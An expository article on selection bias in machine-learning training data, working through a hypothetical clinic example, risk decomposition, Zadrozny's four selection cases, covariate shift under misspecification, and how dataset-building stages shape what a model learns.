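# Selection bias in training data: how the choice of annotated examples changes what a model learns

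## Training data as a selected sample

Selection bias in training data is a systematic difference, caused by how the examples were chosen, between the examples a machine learning model learns from and the population it is used on. In skin cancer diagnosis, for example, doctors send a patient for biopsy only if the lesion already looks suspicious. As Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, a dataset labelled with biopsy results therefore does not represent pigmented skin lesions in general. A model trained on it learns from few of the plainly harmless moles that would be common in a screening clinic.

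Machine learning researchers inherited the problem of selection bias from econometrics and survey statistics. People who answer questionnaires are often self-selected, and in the 1970s the economist James Heckman worked out a correction for selection bias in linear regression. In *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, Zadrozny (2004) restated the problem for classifiers, models that sort cases into categories.

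### Inputs, outcomes and a clinic

Supervised learning infers a prediction rule from examples whose answers somebody has already supplied. Each example pairs an input, X, with an outcome, Y. The input is whatever the model may use when it makes a prediction, such as a scan or a list of symptoms, and the outcome is what it has to predict. Annotation means finding out the outcome and recording it as the example's label. This often costs far more than collecting the inputs, so somebody has to choose which examples to annotate.

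A hypothetical clinic has 10,000 patients. For each patient, X is 1 if they have a certain symptom and 0 if not, and Y is 1 if they have a certain disease and 0 if not.

| | Disease (Y = 1) | No disease (Y = 0) | All patients | Share with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom (X = 1) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 50% |
| No symptom (X = 0) | 600 | 5,400 | 6,000 | 10% |
| All patients | 2,600 | 7,400 | 10,000 | 26% |

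In symbols, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.5 and P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.1, where the vertical bar means "given". The staff can see who has the symptom, but only an expensive test can detect the disease. Nobody at the clinic therefore has the full table, and a model has to learn the table's last column from the patients who get the test.

### Loss, risk and the usual guarantee

A loss function ℓ measures how bad each mistake is. The simplest one assigns 1 to a wrong prediction and 0 to a right one, but the choice depends on how the model will be used. Seldin (2025), in the textbook *Machine Learning*, gives the example of a fire alarm, where a missed fire destroys a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a false alarm costs 2,000 kroner for the fire brigade. For a model that outputs a probability of disease, a common choice is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome.

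The population risk of a model h, R(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], is its expected loss over everyone it is meant for. Suppose a model for the clinic outputs 0.5 for patients with the symptom and 0.1 for the rest. Its average squared loss is 0.25 for patients with the symptom and 0.09 for those without it, so its population risk is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.154. A model that ignores the symptom and outputs 0.26 for everybody has a risk of about 0.192. No model that uses only the symptom can have a risk below 0.154, because squared loss within a group is lowest when the prediction equals the group's true share.

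Computing the population risk requires the full table, so a learning algorithm instead uses the empirical risk, the average loss over the n training examples. Empirical risk minimisation picks the model with the lowest empirical risk from some class of candidates. Most supervised learning is a version of this procedure.

Why should this work? For a single model fixed in advance, the law of large numbers brings the empirical risk towards the population risk as n grows. But the algorithm compares many models on the same data, and a poor one may look good by luck. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by one trial shot each: with enough bad archers in the line-up, one of them will probably hit the bullseye. The guarantee therefore needs a stronger property, uniform convergence, which Sterkenburg (2026) sets out in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. It holds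 when, with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical risk of every model in the class lies within ε of its population risk. Write ĥ for the model that training picks and h* for the best model in the class. Then:

- population risk of ĥ ≤ empirical risk of ĥ + ε, by uniform convergence;
- empirical risk of ĥ ≤ empirical risk of h*, because training picked the model with the lowest empirical risk;
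- empirical risk of h* ≤ population risk of h* + ε, by uniform convergence again.

Together these put the chosen model within 2ε of the best one available. For a class of M models, n examples, a loss between 0 and 1 and a probability of failure δ, Seldin's line of argument gives ε = √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)). With 100 candidate models, 1,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, ε is about 0.064. With 100,000 examples, it falls to about 0.0064.

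The result assumes, as Seldin states, that the training examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that new cases come from the same distribution. His example of a failure is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. When the training examples are a skewed sample of the population, the algebra above still holds, but for the distribution of the selected examples. Training then approaches the model with the lowest selected-sample risk, meaning the expected loss on examples from that distribution, and that model may not be the best one for the population.

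### The sampling indicator and the three groups

To reason about the choice, one needs a variable for it. The sampling indicator S equals 1 if an example enters the training set with its label and 0 if it does not. The selection probability is the probability that S = 1 for an example with given characteristics, for instance P(S = 1 | X = 1) for a patient with the symptom. Three groups of examples then need separate names:

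- The target population is the distribution of inputs and outcomes on which the model is meant to work.
- The annotation pool is the set of unlabelled examples from which somebody picks the ones to annotate.
- The selected sample consists of the examples with S = 1. Its distribution is P(X, Y | S = 1).

In the invented clinic, the pool and the target population are the same as long as the model serves only those 10,000 patients. If the clinic offers the model to the whole country, the two differ, and even a random choice from the pool would not remove the difference. Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* separates the target population from the study sample, and the study sample from the part that is analyzed, and notes that bias can arise at either step or both. Sometimes a single S represents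 both steps. In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) use the population of the United States as an example of a target and let S record whether a patient attended one particular hospital.

How much developers know about the unselected examples depends on what S represents. If S marks which examples in a pool were labeled, developers have X for every example and lack only the labels of those with S = 0. When S marks attendance at one hospital, they may know nothing about the patients who didn't attend beyond what a census or registry publishes.

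### Selection and change in the world

Training data can also differ from the data a model is used on without any selection, because the conditions differ. Castro and colleagues reserve "dataset shift" for this and give the example of a model trained on brain scans from a high-resolution research scanner and then used with ordinary hospital scanners. In sample selection, training and use draw on the same population, but a process that may depend on the individual case determines which examples are included in the training data. In his chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues), Amos Storkey describes the distinction as one between a change in the measurement process and a change in the causes, and calls it subtle but important for modelling.

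The clinic selects its sample when it tests mostly patients with the symptom. If a new strain of the disease produces the symptom less often next winter, that is a change in the world rather than selection. The two problems need different remedies because the clinic could have tested the patients it passed over, but it could not yet have tested next winter's patients.

Liu and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developers trained it on data from three healthcare systems before hospitals across the United States adopted it. Critics later found that it generalised poorly. Selection plausibly explains part of this, but hospitals also differ in how they treat patients and keep records, and poor performance elsewhere does not by itself show how much each factor contributed.

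### Reading a causal diagram

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds once the third is known. Suppose the clinic tests half of the patients with the symptom and a tenth of those without, picking at random within each group. Tested patients then have the disease more often than untested ones, so S and Y are associated. But within each group, the disease is equally common in tested and untested patients, so S is independent of Y given X.

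Conditioning on a variable means analyzing the cases that share one value of it, or keeping only those cases. Any model trained on the selected sample is therefore trained on data conditioned on S = 1, whether or not anyone thought about S.

A causal diagram helps work out which independences to expect. An arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value, while holding all else constant, would change the probabilities of B. A missing arrow is also an assumption, and a strong one, because it rules out any direct effect. These assumptions come from knowledge of how the data arose. Data alone cannot prove them, as Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) stress in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, a primer for dental researchers. Larger diagrams are combinations of three small shapes.

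A **chain** has the form A → B → C. Bashir and colleagues suggest that a higher social position increases knowledge of oral hygiene, which lowers the risk of gum disease. Social position and gum disease are associated, but if this chain is the only link between them, the association disappears among people with equal knowledge. The clinic's testing rule is also a chain, Y → X → S, in which the disease (Y) causes the symptom (X) and the symptom prompts the test (S). Conditioning on the symptom removes the association between disease and test.

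In a **common cause** structure, A ← B → C, B affects both A and C. In the primer's running example, people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease because a higher social position leads to both more shelves and better dental care. Conditioning on the middle variable also removes the association here. Now suppose the clinic's doctors ask about family history and order more tests for patients who have one, but never record it. If Z is family history, the diagram contains S ← Z → Y, which is a backdoor path, a non-causal route that links two variables through an arrow into the first. Conditioning on Z would block this path, but Z is not in the data.

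In the structure A → B ← C, B is a **collider**, a variable with two causes. Even if A and C are independent, they can become associated when one conditions on B. Suppose 1,000 people each toss two coins, and a doorman admits anyone with at least one head. Among the 750 or so people inside, everyone whose first coin fell tails has a head on the second, compared with about half of those whose first coin fell heads. The doorman's rule has created an association between two independent tosses. When input and outcome both affect selection, X → S ← Y, the sampling indicator S is a collider, and training on the selected sample conditions on it.

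### Four ways in which selection can depend on an example

Zadrozny sorts selection into four cases according to how S depends on X and Y. For each case, the table gives an invented rule for which patients the clinic tests, and the share of tested patients who would have the disease, on average, under that rule.

| Case | Testing rule | With symptom | Without symptom | All tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
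| 1. S independent of X and Y | 10% of everybody | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| 2. S independent of Y given X | 50% of those with the symptom, 10% of the rest | 50% | 10% | 41% |
| 3. S independent of X given Y | 50% of those with the disease, 10% of the rest | 83% | 36% | 64% |
| 4. No independence | 50% of those with symptom, disease or both, 10% of the rest | 50% | 36% | 46% |

A sample is unbiased only if selection is independent of both the input X and the label Y. In input-dependent selection, examples are chosen based on X alone, such as a patient's symptoms. This changes the mix of patients, so the overall share with the disease is wrong, but the share within each symptom group stays correct.

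In case 3 only the outcome affects selection, and the share of diseased patients is wrong in both groups. The clinic is five times as likely to test a diseased patient as a healthy one, so the odds of disease (the diseased divided by the healthy) rise fivefold in each group, from 1 to 5 with the symptom and from about 0.11 to 0.56 without it. The frequency of the symptom stays the same, at 77% among the diseased and 27% among the healthy. Zadrozny describes this case as a change in the prior probabilities of the labels, for which correction methods already existed.

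Statisticians who work on missing data have names for these situations, which fit here because an unannotated example is one with a missing Y. Zadrozny matches case 1 to "missing completely at random", case 2 to "missing at random" and case 4 to "missing not at random". She gives no name for case 3, but Castro and colleagues define data as missing not at random when the missingness depends on the missing values, which puts case 3 with case 4. The label "at random" is misleading for case 2, because the clinic may follow a strict rule as long as it uses only information recorded in the data.

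The phrase "sample selection bias" is also ambiguous. After setting out all four cases, Zadrozny uses it only for selection that depends on the input. Storkey reserves it for selection that depends on the outcome and calls the input-dependent kind "simple covariate shift".

Zadrozny considers input-dependent selection the most important case in practice, and at least more realistic than the usual assumption of no selection. However, the condition is hard to meet because X has to include every variable that affects selection and is also related to the outcome. If doctors choose whom to test partly by family history, the model's inputs have to include family history.

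Without it, the clinic is generally in case 4, which covers two mechanisms. In outcome-dependent selection, Y itself affects S, here together with X. In selection on unobservables, something absent from the data affects both S and Y, as the unwritten family history does. Econometricians also use the term "non-ignorable nonresponse" for this, as in *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026). Zadrozny concludes that in case 4 one cannot learn the relation between input and outcome from the selected sample unless the variables that control selection are available for every example, including the rejected ones. Heckman's correction is meant to work without such a record, but it requires assumptions about the part that nobody observed.

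## The risk that training on selected data minimises

Training on a selected sample minimises the selected-sample risk, E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1], while the goal is a low population risk, E[ℓ(h(X), Y)]. The difference between the two risks follows from the definition of conditional probability, regardless of the model or the reason for the selection.

### How selection changes the distribution

For an example with input x and outcome y, the selection probability is P(S = 1 | x, y). Three steps lead from it to the distribution of the selected sample:

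- By the definition of conditional probability, P(x, y | S = 1) = P(x, y, S = 1) / P(S = 1).
- By the same definition, P(x, y, S = 1) = P(x, y) × P(S = 1 | x, y).
- Putting the second line into the first gives P(x, y | S = 1) = P(x, y) × P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1).

The denominator, P(S = 1), is the average selection probability in the population. Examples with an above-average selection probability are overrepresented in the selected sample, and those with a below-average probability are underrepresented.

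Suppose the clinic tests 80% of the patients who have the disease and 20% of those who don't. This can happen even if the staff don't know who is ill, since ill patients may feel worse and ask for the test more often. Overall, the clinic tests 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.2 = 35.6% of its patients. Diseased patients with the symptom make up 20% of the population. By the identity, their share of the selected sample is 0.8/0.356, or about 2.25, times as large, which is 45%. Healthy patients without the symptom fall from 54% of the population to 30% of the sample.

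Zadrozny uses this identity as a step in a proof. Laforgue and Clémençon (2019), in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*, start from a more general form, in which the density of the biased sample relative to the population is ω/Ω, where ω is a "biasing function" of the example and Ω is its population average. Only the relative sizes of ω matter, so testing 40% of the diseased and 10% of the healthy would give a sample half as large with the same distribution. One of their examples concerns durations. If a hospital studies length of stay using only patients who left within 30 days, ω is 1 for stays up to 30 days and 0 for longer ones.

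### The gap between the two risks

Write π for the selection probability P(S = 1 | X, Y) and ℓ for the loss of some fixed model h. Averaging the loss over the selected distribution gives

selected-sample risk = E[ℓπ] / E[π],

where E[π] is the same thing as P(S = 1). Subtracting the population risk, E[ℓ], leaves

selected-sample risk − population risk = (E[ℓπ] − E[ℓ]E[π]) / E[π] = Cov(ℓ, π) / P(S = 1).

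The covariance is positive when the loss and the selection probability tend to be high together. A model that makes its worst mistakes on the examples most likely to be selected therefore has a higher risk on the selected sample than in the population. If its worst mistakes are on examples that are rarely selected, the selected sample understates its risk in the population. Liu and colleagues instead subtract the risk on the selected sample from the risk in the population and call the result the generalization gap, so a positive gap means that the model does worse in the population.

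Because the covariance involves the model's own losses, the gap between selected-sample risk and population risk can differ between models. Selection can make one model's risk look lower than it is and another's look higher, so the model with the lowest selected-sample risk may not have the lowest population risk. A gap that was the same for every model would do no harm to training, because it would leave their ranking unchanged.

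The formula holds for any average, with the loss replaced by whatever one wants to average. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives it for a finite population and traces it to a 1954 paper by Hartley and Ross on ratio estimators. He uses the actual record of who is in the sample instead of the selection probability, which makes the equation exact for each particular sample, chance error included. He then rewrites the error of a sample average as a product of three factors:

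error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity of interest, σ is that quantity's standard deviation, and f is the fraction of the population in the sample. The absolute size of the sample does not appear in the formula. From a large survey around the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. Suppose 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, respond. Then √((1 − f)/f) is almost 10, and with σ near 0.5, even a correlation this small produces an error of about 2.5 percentage points. A simple random sample of about 400 people has a typical error of the same size.

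In a random sample, ρ is not exactly zero either, but it shrinks roughly as 1/√N as the population size N grows. Nothing makes ρ shrink this way when people select themselves into the sample. The same arithmetic applies when the quantity is a model's loss, although ρ then has to be estimated separately for each model.

### What a flexible model learns

A model is flexible, in the sense needed here, if it can output any value for each input separately. Its behaviour under selection is easy to work out. Take one input value x, let p be the share of selected examples with that input that have Y = 1, and let q be the model's output. The average squared loss is

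p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the model, and the second is zero only if q = p. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the general version, in which the expected squared error is the average variance within the groups plus the weighted squared distance of the model's outputs from the group means.

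Log loss gives the same result. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed label, so its average is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). The derivative with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. As the selected sample grows, a flexible model trained with either loss therefore converges to P(y | x, S = 1).

To compare this with the true P(y | x), divide the identity for the joint distribution by the corresponding one for inputs, P(x | S = 1) = P(x) × P(S = 1 | x) / P(S = 1). The factor P(S = 1) cancels, and

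P(y | x, S = 1) = P(y | x) × P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x).

If selection depends only on the input, the last two probabilities are equal and the model converges to the truth. If the outcome still affects selection once the input is known, the fraction differs from 1 for some outcomes, and the model converges to something else. The formula applies only when P(S = 1 | x) is above zero. If the clinic never tested anyone without the symptom, the output for those patients would depend on the model's design and not on data about them.

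### Two ways of choosing whom to test

Under the earlier rule, the clinic tests 50% of patients with the symptom and 10% of the others. Within each group, the share of tested patients who have the disease matches the share among all patients. A flexible model learns these shares and reaches the lowest possible population risk, 0.154.

Its selected-sample risk is higher, at about 0.213. The average squared loss is still 0.25 with the symptom and 0.09 without it, but patients with the symptom now make up 2,000 of the 2,600 people tested, or 77%. The covariance formula gives the same difference from the population risk: Cov(ℓ, π) is 0.01536, and dividing by P(S = 1) = 0.26 yields 0.059. So under input-dependent selection, training can find exactly the right model while an ordinary score on selected data gives an inaccurate measure of its performance.

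Now let the clinic test 80% of the diseased and 20% of the healthy.

| | Tested, with disease | Tested, without disease | Share among the tested | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 1,600 | 400 | 80% | 50% |
| No symptom | 480 | 1,080 | 30.8% | 10% |

The odds of disease are four times too high in both groups, so a flexible model converges to outputs of 0.8 for patients with the symptom and 0.308 for the others. In the population, its squared error is 0.25 + (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.34 for patients with the symptom and 0.09 + (0.308 − 0.1)², or about 0.133, for the others. Its population risk is 0.4 × 0.34 + 0.6 × 0.133 = 0.216, which is worse than the 0.192 of the model that ignores the symptom.

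On the selected sample, however, the ranking is reversed. The wrong model has a risk of 0.183, and the correct model, with outputs of 0.5 and 0.1, has a risk of 0.253. An algorithm that minimises the average training loss will therefore reject the correct model, and will do so more reliably with more data selected in the same way.

How much this matters depends on the loss. If the clinic only wants a yes or no for each patient and counts every mistake equally, the best answer is "yes" wherever the probability of disease is above one half. The distorted model answers "yes" for patients with the symptom and "no" for those without it, which is wrong for 26% of patients. The correct probabilities do no better, because exactly 50% of patients with the symptom have the disease, so either answer is wrong for half of them. Stronger selection would make the distorted model worse. If the clinic tested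 95% of the diseased and 5% of the healthy, 68% of the tested patients without the symptom would have the disease. The model would then answer "yes" for everyone and be wrong for 74% of the population.

Rome and Kreisel, in *Risk Minimization Under Sampling Bias Arising from Customer Interactions*, study a case of this kind at an internet provider. The provider can measure the state of a customer's WiFi at any time, but it learns whether the customer has a problem only if they call. They assume that among customers without a problem, the WiFi measurements have no bearing on who calls, and that customers with a problem are at least as likely to call as those without one, whatever their measurements. For any given measurements, the overall rate of calling is then at least as high as the rate among customers without a problem. By the formula above, customers without a problem are therefore never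 overrepresented among the callers with those measurements, so the model may overestimate the probability of a problem but never underestimates it.

Rome and Kreisel also simulated customers with 20 measurements each. Customers with a problem called more often than others only if their probability of having one exceeded a threshold, t. With t = 0, the best model for the selected distribution had a log loss of 0.82 in the full population, against 0.66 for the best model overall. With t = 0.4 its loss was 0.68, and with t = 0.6 the two models' losses were equal to two decimals. Under some further assumptions, they proved that selection does not make yes-or-no predictions worse when t is at least one half, because the distortion then occurs only where "yes" is already the right answer. They conclude that call data can be used without adjustment in such settings. That is reasonable for sorting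 customers into two groups, but the loss at t = 0 shows that the same data can give poor probabilities.

### An error floor that more data does not remove

Statisticians usually split a trained model's excess risk, meaning its population risk minus that of the best possible prediction rule, into two parts. As *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) sets out, approximation risk arises because the class of candidate models may not contain the best rule, and estimation risk arises because the algorithm has only a finite sample. Selection adds a part between them. As before, h* is the best model in the class for the population and ĥ is the one that training picks. Let f* be the best rule of any kind and h_S the model in the class with the lowest selected-sample risk. Then

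R(ĥ) − R(f*) = [R(h*) − R(f*)] + [R(h_S) − R(h*)] + [R(ĥ) − R(h_S)].

The brackets contain the approximation error, the selection error and the estimation error, in that order. The selection error cannot be negative, because h* has the lowest population risk in the class. Only the estimation error depends on the sample size. It goes to zero as the sample grows, provided that the usual guarantees hold for the selected distribution and that the selected sample covers every kind of example. The floor that remains is the approximation error plus the selection error. In practice, imperfect optimisation adds another term, which is unrelated to selection.

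In the clinic, a flexible model has no approximation error. Under the 80/20 rule, its selection error is 0.216 − 0.154 = 0.062. To let the sample grow, suppose there are many more patients with the same shares of symptom and disease. For each symptom group, the model outputs the share of diseased patients in its sample. The table gives the model's expected population risk, assuming each group appears in its expected proportion.

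| Patients tested | Random choice | 50% with the symptom, 10% of the rest | 80% of the diseased, 20% of the healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1574 | 0.1576 | 0.2199 |
| 1,000 | 0.1543 | 0.1544 | 0.2163 |
| 100,000 | 0.1540 | 0.1540 | 0.2159 |

Input-dependent selection adds very little error here. It wastes some tests on a group the clinic already knows enough about, leaving fewer for the other. Outcome-dependent selection adds far more error, and a thousandfold increase in testing removes only 0.004 of the error. A hundred patients chosen at random would produce a better model than 100,000 chosen under the 80/20 rule.

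The same limit applies wherever an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone gets to see. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, give three examples:

- A court learns whether a defendant commits another crime on bail only if a judge grants bail.
- A bank learns whether an applicant defaults only if it approves the loan.
- An employer learns how well a candidate performs only after hiring them.

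As the number of labelled cases grows, the average error rate on them converges to the error rate among people who received a favourable decision, which generally differs from the error rate among all defendants, applicants or candidates. The difference is especially hard to correct when the judge or loan officer relied on something that is not in the data. Laforgue and Clémençon note that, in general, enlarging the training set does not remove problems of representativeness. They add that no learning method can have statistical guarantees without some understanding of how the bias arose.

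If the clinic knew that it was four times as likely to test a diseased patient as a healthy one, it could divide the odds by four, and the 80/20 floor would disappear. But it cannot learn that ratio from the tested patients alone, because many combinations of true shares and testing rates would produce exactly the same selected sample. Whether it can recover the true shares therefore depends on what else it knows.

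### When the model is too simple for the truth

Input-dependent selection does not change P(Y | X), but a model can learn P(Y | X) only if it can represent it. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) calls a regression model correctly specified if its class of functions includes the true average of Y for each X, and misspecified if not. Training a misspecified model involves trading accuracy on some inputs for accuracy on others. The best trade-off depends on how common each input is in the training data, which selection changes.

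Suppose that x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that y is exactly x², and that the model has to be a straight line. The line with the lowest average squared error has a slope of Cov(x, y)/Var(x). In the population, the covariance and variance are both 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must also pass through the averages of x and y (1/2 and 1/3), so it is y = x − 1/6. Its average squared error is 1/180, or about 0.0056.

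Now let the selection probability be proportional to x, so that large values of x are more common in the sample. Among selected examples, the average of x is 2/3 and the average of y is 1/2. The variance of x is 1/18 and the covariance of x and y is 1/15, which gives a slope of 1.2 and the line y = 1.2x − 0.3.

| Line | Error in the population | Error in the selected sample |
|---|---|---|
| y = x − 1/6 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
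| y = 1.2x − 0.3 | 0.0100 | 0.0033 |

Training on selected data gives a line whose error on the population is 80% higher than that of the population's best line. The new line is closer to the curve near x = 1, where most of the sample lies, and further away near x = 0, where it gives −0.3 instead of 0. This happens even though every label is correct and, given the input, selection does not depend on the outcome. A larger sample would not fix it. The approximation error is 1/180 and the selection error is 1/225. If the model could also use x², both errors would be zero, and training on the selected sample would give the right curve.

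Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove both halves of this contrast in some generality. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the model that gives the observed outcomes the highest probability. If the model is correctly specified and only the distribution of inputs differs, then for a broad range of models no method beats plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The bound on the excess risk still depends on the difference in inputs. In their linear regression example, it is proportional to (‖α‖² + σ²d)/n, where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of inputs, α is how far their average in the target population lies from that in the training data, and σ² is their variance in the target population. With ten inputs, σ² = 1 and ‖α‖² = 30, the bound is four times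 what it would be without the shift in the average, and four times as much data would make up for it. If the model is misspecified, they show that maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer, while a version with importance weights converges to the right one.

How bad can the compromise get? Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for a class that contains a good model, one that is within ε of the truth for every input. They let C be the largest ratio between how common an input is in the target population and how common it is in the training data. Under input-dependent selection this ratio is P(S = 1)/P(S = 1 | x), so in the clinic that tests 50% and 10% it is 0.26/0.1 = 2.6, for patients without the symptom. Their bound on the squared distance between the trained model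 and the truth, averaged over the target population, is of the order of

Cε² + C log(M/δ)/n,

for M candidate models, n examples and a probability of failure δ. The second term shrinks as the sample grows, though it is as if the sample were C times smaller. The first does not shrink. It is also C times larger than the error of the good model, which is at most ε².

Amortila and colleagues prove that the amplification can happen with a class of only two models. Suppose, for example, that 10% of the training data comes from a region that makes up the whole target population, so that C = 10. The good model is off by 0.1 everywhere, so its squared error is 0.01 in both the training data and the target population. The bad model is perfect outside the region and off by slightly less than 0.316 inside it. Its training error is slightly below 0.01, so training selects it, but its squared error in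 the target population is almost 0.1. They also offer a remedy that needs no knowledge of the target population. It compares each model with its rivals only on inputs where their predictions differ considerably, so small gains elsewhere cannot offset large errors in one region.

Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so expressive that correct specification is becoming a fair approximation. The bound from Amortila and colleagues partly supports them, because higher capacity lowers the error floor. If a large network can get within 0.01 of the truth everywhere and no group is badly underrepresented, Cε² is tiny. However, C grows without limit as the selection probability of some group approaches zero, and in the straight-line example it is already infinite at x = 0. The optimality result is also too narrow to fully support the argument, because it requires a sample larger than a threshold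 that grows with the number of parameters, and many large networks have more parameters than training examples. Ge and colleagues themselves cite work on a very flexible family of models in which plain training is provably not optimal when the inputs differ.

### Local and global learners

Zadrozny tried to work out which common learning methods input-dependent selection affects. She called a method local if, with unlimited data, its output depends only on P(y | x), and global if it also depends on P(x), the mix of inputs. A local method is safe from this kind of selection and a global one is not. Her classification rests on how each method uses the data:

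- **Logistic regression** models P(y | x) directly, by passing a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve. She classed it as local.
- **Naive Bayes** estimates how common each input value is within each class and multiplies the results, as if the inputs were independent of one another given the class. Selection changes these frequencies, and the changes do not cancel out. She classed it as global.
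- **Decision trees** split the data on one input at a time. The best split depends on the relation between the outcome and that single input, averaged over all the others, and selection changes the average. She classed them as global.
- **Support vector machines** look for a boundary that separates the classes with the widest possible margin. The hard-margin version has to classify every training example correctly, so it makes no difference how many examples lie in each region, and she classed it as local. The soft-margin version allows mistakes and adds them up, so crowded regions count for more, and she classed it as global.

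She tested four methods on the Adult dataset, census records that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. To create the bias, she made people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training set as older people. Age was one of the inputs, so this was input-dependent selection. She drew 50 biased and 50 unbiased samples at each of a range of training set sizes, trained every method on each sample, and measured the error rate on the full, unbiased test set.

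| Method | Zadrozny's class | Result with biased training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Local | The difference from unbiased training shrank as the training set grew |
| Naive Bayes | Global | The error rate rose as the training set grew |
| Decision tree (C4.5) | Global | Performed very well despite the bias |
| Soft-margin support vector machine | Global | The error rate fell, but the difference from unbiased training did not shrink |

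Three of the four results fit Zadrozny's classes. The naive Bayes result is the most striking, because its predictions got worse as the sample grew, presumably because more data brought the model closer to a wrong limit. The support vector machine shows the error floor more plainly. The decision tree did not behave as predicted. Zadrozny suggested that selection biases the choice of splits but may leave the class estimates at the ends of the branches correct, which would be true if the inputs along each branch included everything that linked selection to the outcome.

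The straight-line example points to a problem with the classification. Logistic regression also fits a fixed shape, and if the true P(y | x) has another shape, the best fit depends on where the data lie. Fan, Davidson and colleagues, including Zadrozny, corrected the classification in *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*. They point out that Zadrozny had assumed, without saying so, that the true model was among the candidates for the local methods but not for the global ones. Whether a method is local or global depends on the dataset as well as the method. It behaves as local when the true model is among the candidates and as global otherwise.

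Two simulations showed that supposedly global methods could be local. The first used 100 generated datasets, each with 1,000 examples and 20 yes-or-no inputs. One input determined the probability of each class, and a different one determined selection. Naive Bayes can represent the relation between these inputs and the class exactly, and the biased samples did not harm it. In the second simulation, which was similar, ten of the inputs governed the class and one of the other ten governed selection. Decision trees were also unaffected.

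Their evidence for the opposite claim, that supposedly local methods can be global, is weaker. They trained classifiers to tell apart pairs of internet newsgroups, using either a random sample of posts or only the earlier ones, and tested the second kind on later posts. The error rates for three of the pairs, in per cent, were:

| Method | Training posts | Baseball and hockey | Middle East and guns | Mac and religion |
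|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Random | 11.9 | 10.15 | 11.1 |
| | Earlier only | 11.4 | 10.3 | 10.7 |
| Support vector machine | Random | 24.8 | 18.4 | 22.9 |
| | Earlier only | 26.1 | 21.4 | 23.6 |
| Decision tree | Random | 13.3 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| | Earlier only | 15.7 | 20.3 | 18.4 |

Fan and colleagues list these pairs as cases in which the bias harmed both logistic regression and the support vector machine. The results for logistic regression barely support this, since its error rate changed by half a point at most and fell in two of the three cases. The design also mixes selection with change over time. The word "Waco" was frequent in the earlier posts about guns and absent from the later ones because public interest had moved on, and selecting different earlier posts would not have fixed that. Fan and colleagues inferred that the bias depended only on the input because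 each newsgroup was equally common in both periods. This does not follow, because the relation between words and newsgroups can change while the totals stay the same.

The straight-line example and the proof by Ge and colleagues already establish the theoretical correction, and the decision tree results illustrate it, with the caveat about time. C4.5 performed well despite the skewed ages in the Adult data, but its error rate nearly doubled on the posts about the Middle East and guns. A developer therefore cannot tell from the method alone whether input-dependent selection will harm it. They would have to know whether the true relation is among the candidate models, and Fan and colleagues note that nobody can check this completely for realistic problems, where the true function is unknown.

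## Tracing the selection and testing what can be recovered

Whether a model can learn the right P(y | x) from a selected sample depends on what influenced S. Developers who collect their own data can control these influences, but those who use an existing dataset have to reconstruct them from study protocols, code and the people who built the dataset. They can then draw the influences as a causal diagram and check whether S is independent of Y given X.

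### Listing the stages

Most examples pass through several decisions on their way into a training set. Castro and colleagues advise reconstructing the full story of a dataset before drawing its diagram. Four stages are worth examining separately:

- **Entry to the pool.** Who could have been in the data at all? Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, give the example of a million-dollar contest in 2017 to predict lung cancer from CT scans. The people in its dataset had to meet criteria such as being smokers and having had no recent pneumonia, so a model trained on it might mistake signs of another disease for cancer.
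- **Choice for annotation.** Who decided which examples got a label, and what did they look at?
- **Quality control.** Which examples did somebody discard afterwards, for instance because a scan was blurred or two annotators disagreed?
- **Class balancing.** Did an engineer drop examples of the common outcome so that the rare one would make up more of the training set?

Each stage has its own indicator, which is 1 for examples that pass, with arrows into it from everything that influenced the decision. A stage decided by lottery has no arrows into it. S is 1 only for examples that pass every stage, so the selection probability P(S = 1 | x, y) is the product of the probabilities of passing each stage, given that the example passed the earlier ones. If even one stage depends on the outcome, the whole selection usually does too.

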